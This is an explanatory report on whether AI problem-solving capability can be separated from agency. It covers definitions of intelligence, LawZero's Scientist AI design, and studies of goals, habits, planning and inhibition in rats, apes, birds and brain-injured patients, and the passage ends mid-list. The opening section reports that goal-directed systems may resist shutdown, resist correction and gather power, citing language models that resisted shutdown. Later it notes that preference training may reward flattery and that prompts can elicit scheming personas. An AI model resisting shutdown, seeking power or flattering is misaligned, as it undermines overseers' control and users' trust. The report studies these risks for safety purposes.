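# Can problem-solving capability be separated from agency in AI systems?

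## What do problem-solving capability and agency mean?

A route planner searches a road map for routes between two points and lists them with their travel times. A person then chooses one and drives. A self-driving car runs much the same search, but it also picks the route, steers, brakes for pedestrians and looks for another way round when it meets a closed road. The two machines may be equally good at finding routes, but only the car goes on to select and carry out actions until it arrives.

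The car has more of what AI researchers call *agency*. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have long asked whether a machine could be extremely good at solving problems while having little or no agency. Several proposals for safe advanced AI depend on this being possible.

Separating capability from agency is appealing because a capable system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, resist correction and gather power. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays on and has more money, computing power or influence, so this holds even if nobody gave the system those aims and its goal is dull. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work suggesting that such subgoals follow from nearly any goal, and cites experiments in which some language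 models resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished. A system that favours no outcome has no reason of its own to resist shutdown or gather power, because shutting it down would not prevent anything it favours. It would not be working against the people in charge of it, but it could still do harm if its answers were wrong or someone misused them. The paper leaves both dangers outside its safety argument.

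*Problem-solving capability* is how well a system finds correct or useful answers to hard problems, whoever set them. *Agency* is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions to bring about outcomes it favours. One component of agency is *goal-directedness*, which means favouring some outcomes over others and choosing outputs accordingly. Another is the system's *affordances*, the actions open to it, such as displaying text, running code, sending messages or turning a steering wheel. Other definitions are possible, and the choice matters because some well-known definitions of intelligence settle whether capability can be separated from agency without any examination of actual systems.

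### Definitions that build goals into intelligence

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), called pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". He illustrated this by comparing how things with and without minds behave at an obstacle. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. Air bubbles in an upturned jar of water stay at the top, but a frog that swims up for air and hits the glass goes back down and searches until it finds the rim.

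James proposed a test for mind, which he used to define the subject matter of psychology. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow him and define intelligence itself as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. By that definition, something without goals has no intelligence, however good its answers are. Their definition of an agent is also broad enough to include viruses, computer programs and thermostats, so hardly any useful machine would lack agency.

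Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, got to a similar place by collecting psychologists' definitions and looking for what they had in common. Intelligence, they concluded, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns sending signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and it keeps the coins when it guesses right. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Its universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

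Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

π is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far into a next action. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. A ten-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight, so a twenty-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth. An agent's intelligence, Υ, is its expected reward summed over all environments in E, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, excels at chess but does badly in nearly every other environment, so its Υ is very low. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure computes K.

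*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects giving simple ones more weight. Different weights would not help separate capability from goals, because V contains the goals, and without a reward there are no values to sum.

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. The route planner is a reasonable counterexample. Its skill is useful and easy to observe, since anyone can drive the routes and time them, but the goal it serves belongs to the driver. One could fit the planner into their formula by awarding it a point for every good route, as Legg and Hutter do for prediction and classification problems. But the points describe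 how an examiner marks the answers, and they leave open whether the planner itself favours any outcome.

Even so, starting from agents is an entrenched habit in the field. Wong observes in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents without ever defending that premise. Some definitions are exceptions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which Legg and Hutter also compiled, includes "the ability to solve hard problems", which does not specify whose problems they are.

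### Definitions that keep them apart

LawZero, the AI safety organisation where Bengio works, takes agency apart. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say that it rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code.
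- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the world and act on them. Given two outcomes that are alike in every other respect, a goal-directed system favours one. A chess engine favours winning.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason, and to use the resulting knowledge efficiently.

Their subtlest example concerns classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference between the categories, but it acquires one if its developers make one category count double. Similarly, suppose the company behind the route planner tunes its list so that more drivers pass a sponsor's petrol stations. The planner can still only show a list, and it searches the map as well as before, but its outputs now favour an outcome in the world. Its goal-directedness has risen while its affordances have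 stayed the same.

LawZero relies on this independence in designing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the world accurately without preferring any outcome. How much the separation improves safety is less certain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the design, argues that the dangers of advanced AI require all three pillars, and that removing any one would be enough to address most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing a pillar substantially reduces the risks.

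*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to act directly on an environment, which is close to LawZero's affordances. Generality is the ability to work well across many tasks. Goal complexity, as *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) explains it, includes breaking large objectives into subgoals and planning over long periods. Generality and goal complexity are both partly capabilities, so under this scheme a system tends to count as more of an agent just by becoming more capable.

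Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make the best case against separating problem-solving capability from agency. They list seven capacities that together make up agency: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They argue that intelligence and agency had to evolve together, because a creature finds out where its expectations were wrong by acting. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and grew stronger as its developers removed human input. Yet they also note that people do not usually count AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as an agent, because all it does is predict. Since their argument is about where capability comes from, it gives good reason to suspect that the easiest way to develop capability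 is through agency, but no reason to think that the two are the same.

Measurement is another reason to keep capability and agency separate. When a system fails to reach a goal, it may lack the goal or the skill, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behaviour alone can confuse the two. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that cannot get any cheese. If researchers judge the mouse only against the best it could have done, wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by first testing a model's separate skills, then measuring how fully the model applies them to a larger task. A weak model that uses all its skills can then score higher than a strong one that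 does not. The measure covers only goals given by a user, which is narrower than favouring outcomes in general, but it would be impossible if capability were part of the definition of agency.

The definitions in the rest of this report treat goal-directedness and affordances as matters of degree, as LawZero does, but unlike LawZero's, they don't include intelligence in agency. They therefore leave open whether capability and agency always rise together.

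### How training shapes a language model

The best-known AI systems today are built around large language models, networks of adjustable numbers called weights that take in text and produce text. Developers train them in stages, beginning with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a large fixed body of data, mostly human text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training software adjusts the weights so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so pretraining never rewards a model for making something happen, and Fornasiere and colleagues do not regard a purely predictive model as goal-directed. However, the people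 who wrote the text had goals, and a model that is good at continuing human writing can also continue the writing of someone who schemes or is afraid of dying. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a prompt can elicit such a persona, including aims that the prompt never mentioned.

*Reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Legg and Hutter borrowed their exchange of actions and rewards from this method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer, so it may reward flattery as readily as accuracy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits mathematics and programming,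 where a checker can tell whether the answer is right or the code works. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding outputs for their effects on evaluators adds pressure towards outputs that steer the world. They fear this could produce what they call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

Affordances mostly come from outside the model. Developers surround it with a *scaffold*, code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a memory, and determines what happens to its outputs. An *AI agent* is a system of this kind that takes many steps towards a goal, choosing and carrying out actions itself. The same model can answer single questions in a chat window or be part of an agent, so it makes little sense to ask how much agency a model has without describing the system around it.

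### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that capability and agency "come apart" could mean any of these:

1. Capability and agency are different concepts.
2. They vary independently in the minds that already exist.
3. Engineers can build a highly capable system that has no goals.
4. Systems like that are what people will actually build.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Having a heart and having kidneys are different concepts, yet animals with hearts nearly always have kidneys too. Likewise, a clean definition of agency doesn't show how agency varies in nature. Engineers also aren't limited to what occurs in nature. They build wheels, for example, which no animal has. If all clever animals turned out to pursue goals with determination, that might reflect how evolution had to produce cleverness, and a machine trained on text could be different.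 A species that solves puzzles well but pursues goals badly would also be weak evidence that the engineering proposals can work, because it would still have some goals and the proposals need a system with almost none.

The route planner shows that problem-solving capability and agency are different concepts. It also shows that engineers can build a useful problem-solver that has no goals, at least for one narrow problem that people already know how to write down as a search. It is poor evidence about whether a machine could do original science without having goals.

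A design can be possible and safe but still unpopular, so what people will build is a separate question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that tools naturally develop into agents because complex real-world work requires autonomous decisions under uncertainty. Chai and Railton similarly argue that nobody would take a driverless taxi if they had to specify every action along the way. Both could be right about the demand for agents even if it is possible to build a highly capable system without goals.

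## Can skilled behaviour exist without well-organized goals?

Spiders weave webs, ants build nests and honeybees direct one another to nectar. These behaviours are at least as complex as anything a monkey does, yet most people think monkeys are more intelligent. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke University, starts from this puzzle in *Die Evolution des Handelns* (2024), the German edition of his book *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He argues that control matters more than complexity. An ant's evolved biology determines nearly everything it does, while a monkey seems to make informed decisions of its own, even when doing something simple.

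If he is right, insects have skill with very little *goal organization*, which means forming, ranking and sequencing goals and maintaining them over time. But their skill is as narrow as the route planner's. A spider can't apply its web-building skill to bridges, because the web's design evolved over millions of generations and the spider only carries it out. It would be more surprising if an animal or a person could be good at unfamiliar problems while organizing goals badly.

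### Tomasello's four types of agent

Tomasello's model of agency, which he applied to artificial agents in 2025, begins with the thermostat. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he contrasts a thermostat with a fan, which runs until someone turns it off. A thermostat has a goal (the temperature on the dial), a thermometer, and a mechanism that compares the reading with the goal and switches on the cooling when the room is too warm. As the room cools, the thermometer measures the new temperature and the mechanism compares again, a loop engineers call *feedback control*. Tomasello argues that anything that behaves intelligently without outside direction must contain such a loop, and he sorts animals by what they have in addition to it.

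He thinks these loops evolved because the world is unpredictable. Every squirrel is born ready to hide nuts, but no gene could specify the best place for one particular nut in one particular garden, so the squirrel has to look around and choose.

*Goal-directed agents* have the basic loop. Tomasello's example is lizards, which stand in for the ancient vertebrates he cannot observe. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, emptywheel's blog post about Tomasello's book, contrasts lizards with nematode worms. A nematode moves along and food either enters its mouth or doesn't, while a lizard has to leave its hiding place, get to where the insects are and pick one out. The lizard can do this in places it has never seen before, but its decisions are simple: it goes for the insect or stays put.

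*Intentional agents* have an executive layer above the loop. Squirrels represent early mammals here. A squirrel can imagine several actions, compare their likely outcomes and then choose one. Spinuzzi (2023), in *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*, describes this as adding either-or choices to the lizard's go-or-don't-go decisions. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look back and forth, which Tomasello takes as a sign that they are comparing the two paths. The executive layer also lets a mammal override an emotion or hold back an impulse.

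*Rational agents*, the great apes, have a further layer that monitors the decision itself. Tomasello's review *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers hid food in one of two opaque tubes. Apes that had watched the hiding chose a tube almost immediately, while apes that had not watched bent down and looked inside first. In a follow-up, apes didn't look if they had heard the food rattle in one of the tubes. If they looked into an empty tube, they chose the other one without checking it. They also searched more when the reward was better. A simple rule of taking the food if you know where it is and otherwise searching could explain the first result, but the results together are easier to explain if the apes can tell what information they are missing and whether it is worth the effort of getting it.

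Humans are *socially normative agents*, who can share a goal and hold each other to it. Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026), in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, compare young children with chimpanzees. Three-year-olds who already have their reward from a joint task keep working until their partner gets one too, and they protest if a partner deliberately stops cooperating. Some chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, but on this account each is trying to catch the monkey for itself, and none intends to share the meat.

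Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) doubt that the boundaries fall where Tomasello puts them. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, they see no reason to start with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Their own scheme has five levels, starting with the cell, and allows gradual transitions between the upper three. Tomasello concedes much of this. He told Carroll that there was little research on fish, and that he didn't know about insects and octopuses, which are not on the evolutionary line that leads to humans. In his book, he also allows that ants, spiders and bees make a few tightly constrained decisions.

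The boundary between apes and humans is also open to dispute. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals*, argues that cooperation varies by degree and that the supposed marks of human cooperation are unreliable. One is that children prefer to share rewards with whoever helped earn them, whereas chimpanzees share with neighbours and companions. But many adults don't share as children do. In one indigenous community in Siberia, for example, hunters distribute meat widely, including to people who took no part in the hunt.

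Gradual boundaries would not weaken the idea that animals differ in how they control their behaviour by much. A more serious limitation is that Tomasello's types differ in cognitive skill as well as in control. An animal can't compare imagined actions unless it can imagine them, and it needs some ability to reason to work out what information it is missing. Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* describes each step as needing an additional layer of cognitive capacity. An ape therefore ranks above a lizard in both skill and control, so we can't tell from the ranking whether either could exist without the other. Answering that requires experiments, preferably ones in which the same behaviour can occur with or without a goal behind it.

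### Goals and habits

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food. It may also be pressing out of habit, because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. The two look identical as long as the food keeps coming and the rat still likes it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to tell them apart, which psychologists call *outcome devaluation*. It has three steps:

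1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, make the pellets unattractive. Adams and Dickinson let the rats eat pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds of this, the rats ate fewer pellets.
3. Return the rat to the lever, deliver no pellets at all, and count how often it presses.

The third step has to omit the pellets because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that the lever now brings something nasty, and it would slow down even if it had started out pressing from habit. Without pellets, it has to combine its knowledge that pressing produces pellets with its knowledge that pellets are now disgusting. A goal-directed rat should therefore press less, while a rat with a habit should press as much as before.

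A rat that has been ill might also press less for another reason, such as a general loss of appetite. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, explain how the original experiment dealt with this. The rats earned one food by pressing and received a different food for free. Adams and Dickinson then used illness to put the rats off one food or the other. The rats pressed significantly less when they had been put off the food they had worked for, so the illness alone could not account for the drop.

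In a later study, published in 1982, Adams varied the amount of practice, giving some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before he spoiled the food. In the test, the rats with 100 presses cut back, but those with 500 pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good. This is clear evidence that a learned action can persist when the goal it was learned for no longer controls it, although pressing a lever takes little skill.

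Heavy practice doesn't always have this effect. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats remained sensitive to the value of the food even after extensive training if they had been able to choose between actions that produced different foods. One explanation is that a rat that regularly gets two foods keeps a detailed memory of each, so it notices when one loses its value. Another is that having a choice keeps the rat aware of what each action leads to. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson compared these explanations in 2010 by giving all their rats similar amounts of both foods. Only the rats that had been choosing between two levers stayed sensitive, which favours the second explanation. However, the other rats had received one of the foods without pressing a lever, and they might have attended less to that food.

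Klossek and colleagues closed this gap with 42 children aged three and four. Touching a red butterfly on a screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching a green butterfly played clips from another. Half the children saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the other half saw only one at a time. Each group earned about ten clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then spoiled one cartoon by playing its three clips five times in a row. In the final minute, when touching the butterflies did nothing, the children who had been choosing preferred the butterfly that had played the other cartoon. The children who had never had a choice showed no such preference, even though they had also earned both cartoons through their own actions.

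The evidence that practice alone turns goal-directed behaviour into habit is weaker in people than in rats. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining made adults less sensitive to a drop in the reward's value, but in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally.

A goal can also stop influencing one part of a sequence of actions while still influencing another. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for a drink. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. In the last training session, the drink was sugar water. The researchers made eight rats ill immediately afterwards and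 the other eight ill six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, with no drink available, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often.

In a second experiment, the researchers let some of the rats taste the sugar water again after the illness, and these rats did less of the first action as well. Balleine and colleagues concluded that the last step before a reward responds more or less directly to a change in the reward's value, whereas an earlier step changes only after the animal has experienced the reward as unpleasant. This would also explain why Rescorla's rats pressed less for a spoiled food without having tasted it again. His rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing came close to the end of the sequence.

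The rats had learned the sequence well enough to get their drink, yet no single up-to-date goal governed both steps. They were somewhat like a person who no longer likes a restaurant but still drives there, and only then refuses to go in.

### Planning ahead

Outcome devaluation shows whether a goal is controlling an action now. An animal with well-organized goals should also be able to act on a need it doesn't have yet. Rosslenbroich and colleagues give the example of a lion, which combines many movements flexibly when it hunts but does not plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow. Squirrels do store food for the winter, but the paper cites work that treats this as a fixed action pattern rather than the pursuit of a goal the squirrel has in mind. This is compatible with Tomasello's point about squirrels, because a squirrel could choose where to put a nut without knowing why it is hiding it.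 Good evidence of planning therefore has to come from tasks that evolution has not prepared the animal for.

*Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, 2006) describes an experiment in which bonobos and orangutans first learned to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and let each ape take something from a collection of suitable and unsuitable tools before it went to wait in another room. When the ape returned an hour later, it could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. The apes did this more often than in a comparison condition, and a further experiment extended the result to a delay of 14 hours.

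*Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, 2017) reports experiments on five ravens, which don't normally use tools in the wild. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Later, with the box out of sight, the experimenters offered them the stone along with several useless objects, then brought the box back after a delay. The ravens took the stone and used it successfully roughly four times in five. They did about as well at picking out a token that a person would later exchange for food, and they also succeeded with a delay of 17 hours. They usually passed up a small treat that they could have eaten immediately.

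Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf pointed out in a reply the same year that the stone had led to food during training and the other objects hadn't. A raven that took whatever it most associated with food would pass the test without expecting the box to return. Johan Lind's *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018) supported this objection by simulating the experiments on apes and ravens. When an action leads to food, his learning model raises the value of the action and of the objects that come before the food, so a tool becomes valuable in itself. This can explain why a bird would prefer a stone to a small treat. The model doesn't simulate future events, yet it reproduced the main patterns in both experiments.

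An experiment in *New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use* (Boeckle et al., 2020) is harder to explain this way. A crow saw an apparatus with food in it, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Some of the objects were tools that had been useful before but didn't suit this apparatus, so the crow could not succeed just by picking something that had once earned it food. The crows chose the right tool for the apparatus they had seen.

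Together, these experiments make it likely that some birds and apes can plan, though not very far. Tomasello told Carroll that apes do "a little bit of planning", but not nearly as much as humans. Ravens and crows are good at mechanical puzzles, but the evidence that they plan is limited to a single tool and a delay of less than a day. This fits the idea that an animal can be better at solving problems than at organizing its goals. But we would also expect these results if animals planned more than this and researchers had not yet found a way to test it.

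### Brain injuries that separate the two

Neurologists can study the same question in people by giving a patient an ordinary intelligence test and then watching how the patient copes with a busy afternoon. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) did this in *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* with three people who had injuries involving the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence.

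The researchers then gave the patients a list of errands to do in a pedestrian shopping precinct, such as buying a loaf of brown bread, finding out the price of tomatoes and being in a certain place 15 minutes after the start. The patients also had to follow a few rules, such as spending as little money as possible. In another test, indoors, they had 15 minutes to work on six tasks, including arithmetic and naming pictures, and had to attempt all six. Each item on both lists was easy by itself, but all three patients had severe trouble with both tests. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the rest.

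Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They thought the patients could form an intention but failed to bring it back to mind later, when nothing around them prompted it. This would explain the patients' good test scores. In an intelligence test, the examiner presents one problem at a time and says when to start, so the examiner organizes most of the goals.

There were only three patients, and one of them had broader difficulties. But the other two also did well on other tests of frontal lobe function, and they are strong evidence against the idea that high intelligence automatically brings an ability to manage several goals at once.

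Shallice and Burgess's patients were active but badly organized, while people with *auto-activation deficit* start almost nothing unless someone prompts them. This rare condition follows damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help turn motives into movement. Left alone, a patient may sit in the same place for hours, and many report that their minds are empty. *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia* (Laplane et al., 1984) describes three people who developed the condition after toxic damage to the brain. Their intellectual capacities were normal, their movement was normal or only mildly impaired, and they became active when other people stimulated them. Some later patients also had problems with memory or with tests of frontal lobe function, so the condition does not always leave the intellect intact.

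These patients evidently still value some rewards more than others, but this no longer affects how hard they try. In *Disconnecting Force from Money*, Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. When the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip, the two groups performed equally well. In a second task, participants chose how hard to squeeze, and a stronger grip won them a larger share of a sum of money that varied. The people with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, and those with auto-activation deficit did not. Yet their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, responded to the money in much the same way as in the other group.

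Auto-activation deficit therefore separates problem-solving from initiative, but it doesn't remove preferences. The patients had also acquired their abilities before they became ill, over years of pursuing goals. Their cases, like those of Shallice and Burgess's patients, are good evidence that intelligence can survive when goals stop organizing behaviour, but they can't show whether intelligence could develop without goals, which Chai and Railton doubt.

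## Are better problem-solving species better at inhibition?

Comparisons between species can show whether problem-solving evolved together with control over behaviour, which brain injuries can't show. One part of that control is *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back an impulsive or previously learned response that would defeat the goal. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) gives the example of a stalking wolf, which has to hold off pouncing until the right moment.

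In Tomasello's scheme, inhibition comes with the executive layer that squirrels have and lizards lack. *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* (2025) fits that prediction, but fish are harder to fit into the scheme. *ManyFishes* (2025), which describes a large collaboration on fish cognition, gives the example of cleaner wrasses, which eat against their preference to avoid losing the client fish they feed from.

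If the best problem-solvers were always the best at inhibition, that would suggest that control comes with capability. A species that was good at one and poor at the other would show a *dissociation*, which would suggest that the two abilities are at least partly separate. It would not show that the species lacked goals, because a parrot that bangs its beak on a transparent tube may want the walnut inside just as much as a parrot that walks round to the open end.

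### Three tests of inhibition

The *cylinder task* is the most common test. An experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube that is open at both ends, and the animal learns to take the food from one of the ends. Once it does this reliably, the experimenter switches to a transparent tube. The animal can now see the food and is tempted to reach straight for it, which would mean hitting the wall. In the usual version, each animal gets ten trials, and a trial counts as correct only if the animal goes to an opening without touching the wall first. The animal gets the food even if it touches the wall, so a mistake has little consequence. Besides restraint, passing requires the animal to apply what it learned with the opaque tube to the new one, and to know that a transparent object can still be solid.

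The *A-not-B task* tests whether an animal can resist a habit. The psychologist Jean Piaget devised it to study what infants understand about hidden objects. An experimenter hides food under container A several times, then moves it to container B while the animal watches. The animal fails if it searches under A again. To pass, it has to resist the habit, but it also has to follow the experimenter's hands and remember where the food went.

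In *delay of gratification* tasks, an animal can take a modest reward now or wait for a better one. In some versions, it holds a piece of food that it can later trade for something better. In others, food piles up in front of the animal until it starts eating.

Beran (2015) argues in *The comparative science of "self-control"* that only the third test measures self-control, though many researchers say all three do. By his definition, a test of self-control must offer at least two known options, the animal must prefer one of them if all else is equal, and getting that one must take more time or effort. The cylinder task offers no smaller reward to turn down, so the animal only has to stop itself from making a movement. An animal that waits for a better reward also has to decide whether the wait is worth it.

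### Brain size, apes and crows

The largest comparison is *The evolution of self-control* (2014), in which MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' performance, and it explained considerably more of the variation than brain volume adjusted for body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, while social group size made little difference. Great apes scored highest, with chimpanzees correct on every cylinder trial and gorillas on 94%, compared with about 27% for song sparrows.

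MacLean and colleagues describe both tasks as problem-solving tasks that measure self-control, so they had no separate score for problem-solving to compare with inhibition. Brain volume is only a proxy for problem-solving, which makes their result weaker evidence than it appears that problem-solving and inhibition improve together as brains get bigger. Their sample also included 23 primate species but only seven bird species, none of them crows or ravens.

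In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, all of which had experience with transparent objects. The ravens were correct on every trial, the jackdaws on 97% and the crows on 92%. The jackdaws did slightly better than MacLean's gorillas, although a jackdaw's brain has a volume of about 5 cubic centimetres and a gorilla's about 490.

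Animals with even smaller brains can score well. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) tested great tits, whose brains are about 3% the size of a raven's. Birds that had lived with a transparent cylinder for a few days were correct on 80% of trials, about the same as MacLean's rhesus macaques. Birds without that experience were correct on 61%, so part of the apparent difference in restraint between species may come from what the animals had seen before.

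Crows and ravens are excellent at mechanical puzzles, and great tits are known for picking up new ways of finding food, so these results undermine brain volume as a general measure but not the link between problem-solving and inhibition. One possible alternative was to count neurons, since birds pack far more of them into a given volume than mammals do. Parrots were an obvious group to test next because their brains are at least as large as those of crows and have a similar density of neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain. Several parrot species also match apes and crows on demanding tests of physical and social reasoning.

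### Parrots are poor at one kind of inhibition

In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) gave the cylinder task to 38 hand-raised parrots from four species. They expected the parrots to do about as well as crows and apes, but the birds were correct on only 45% of trials on average, and the African greys on only 34%. Unfamiliarity with transparent surfaces probably doesn't explain the result, because the birds had spent two months interacting with people through a Plexiglas panel.

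However, some of the touches that counted as errors didn't look like attempts to get the food. The researchers rescored the trials from video, dividing the tube into three sections and counting a touch as an error only if it landed on the section that held the food. This raised the average score to 57%. Great green macaws rose from 59% to 77%, and in their last five trials, all the touches originally counted as errors were on sections without food. They had probably worked out the task and were either exploring the tube or bored. Rescoring hardly helped the African greys, which went from 34% to 35%, because most of their errors were grabs at the walnut.

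The greys were only about a year old, so they might not have finished developing. Brucks, Petelle and colleagues tested birds from the same group again when they were at least five, this time on their willingness to wait (*Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, 2021). A rotating tray brought a sunflower seed within reach after five seconds and a piece of walnut some time later, and the bird could take only one. All the parrots preferred walnut, but the seed stayed in front of them while they waited. The researchers lengthened the delay once a bird had waited in at least four out of ten trials in two consecutive sessions.

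The table compares the cylinder scores from Kabadayi and colleagues with the longest delays the birds mastered in the experiment by Brucks and colleagues.

| Species | Cylinder: any touch is an error | Cylinder: only touches aimed at the food are errors | Longest delay mastered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| African grey | 34% | 35% | 29 seconds |
| Blue-headed macaw | 33% | 36% | 12 seconds |
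| Blue-throated macaw | 51% | 67% | 8 seconds |
| Great green macaw | 59% | 77% | 20 seconds |

The African greys were among the worst at the cylinder task and the best at waiting, with one bird lasting 50 seconds. They also chose sensibly, nearly always taking the walnut immediately when it came first. Maturing between the tasks can't easily explain the reversal, because the blue-headed macaws were also a year old when they took the cylinder task and were still much less patient than the greys. An experimenter effect is harder to rule out, because a different person tested the greys, although she had trained with the person who tested the macaws.

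*Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes an experiment in which another African grey, Griffin, waited far longer. Griffin had learned that each token in a cup stood for a piece of cashew. The experimenter showed him two cups, moved the one with more tokens out of reach, and told him to wait. If he touched the nearer cup, he got the smaller number of pieces at once. The delay varied unpredictably between 10 seconds and 15 minutes, and Griffin waited in most trials, sometimes for the full 15 minutes.

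Griffin was one heavily trained bird, and the tokens may have helped by keeping the nuts out of sight. Three other African greys, watching real food pile up in front of them, started eating within about three seconds. Patience evidently depends a great deal on the test. Even so, the results from Brucks and colleagues are good evidence that a species can be poor at stopping a movement and comparatively good at waiting for something better. It therefore makes little sense to rank species by "inhibition" without saying which kind.

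### Fifteen species of songbird

None of these experiments compared inhibition with a separate measure of problem-solving. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) did so in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, using 203 birds from 15 species of passerine, the order of perching birds that contains about half of all bird species. They caught 178 of the birds in the wild in New York State. The other 25 were canaries and zebra finches. Each species had between 12 and 19 birds, and every bird went through the same tests over six days:

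- For problem-solving, the birds had to get food out of four containers by pulling out a cork, flipping a lid, tearing through foil or dragging out a box by a stick. They had no training, and they had up to ten attempts of five minutes at each puzzle. Between 80 and 139 of the 203 birds solved any given one.
- For inhibition, they took the cylinder task until they got seven trials in a row right, or until they had done 50 trials.
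- For associative learning, they had to find out which of two colours, yellow or green, marked the container with the food.
- For reversal learning, the researchers switched the colours the next day, and the birds had to learn the opposite rule.

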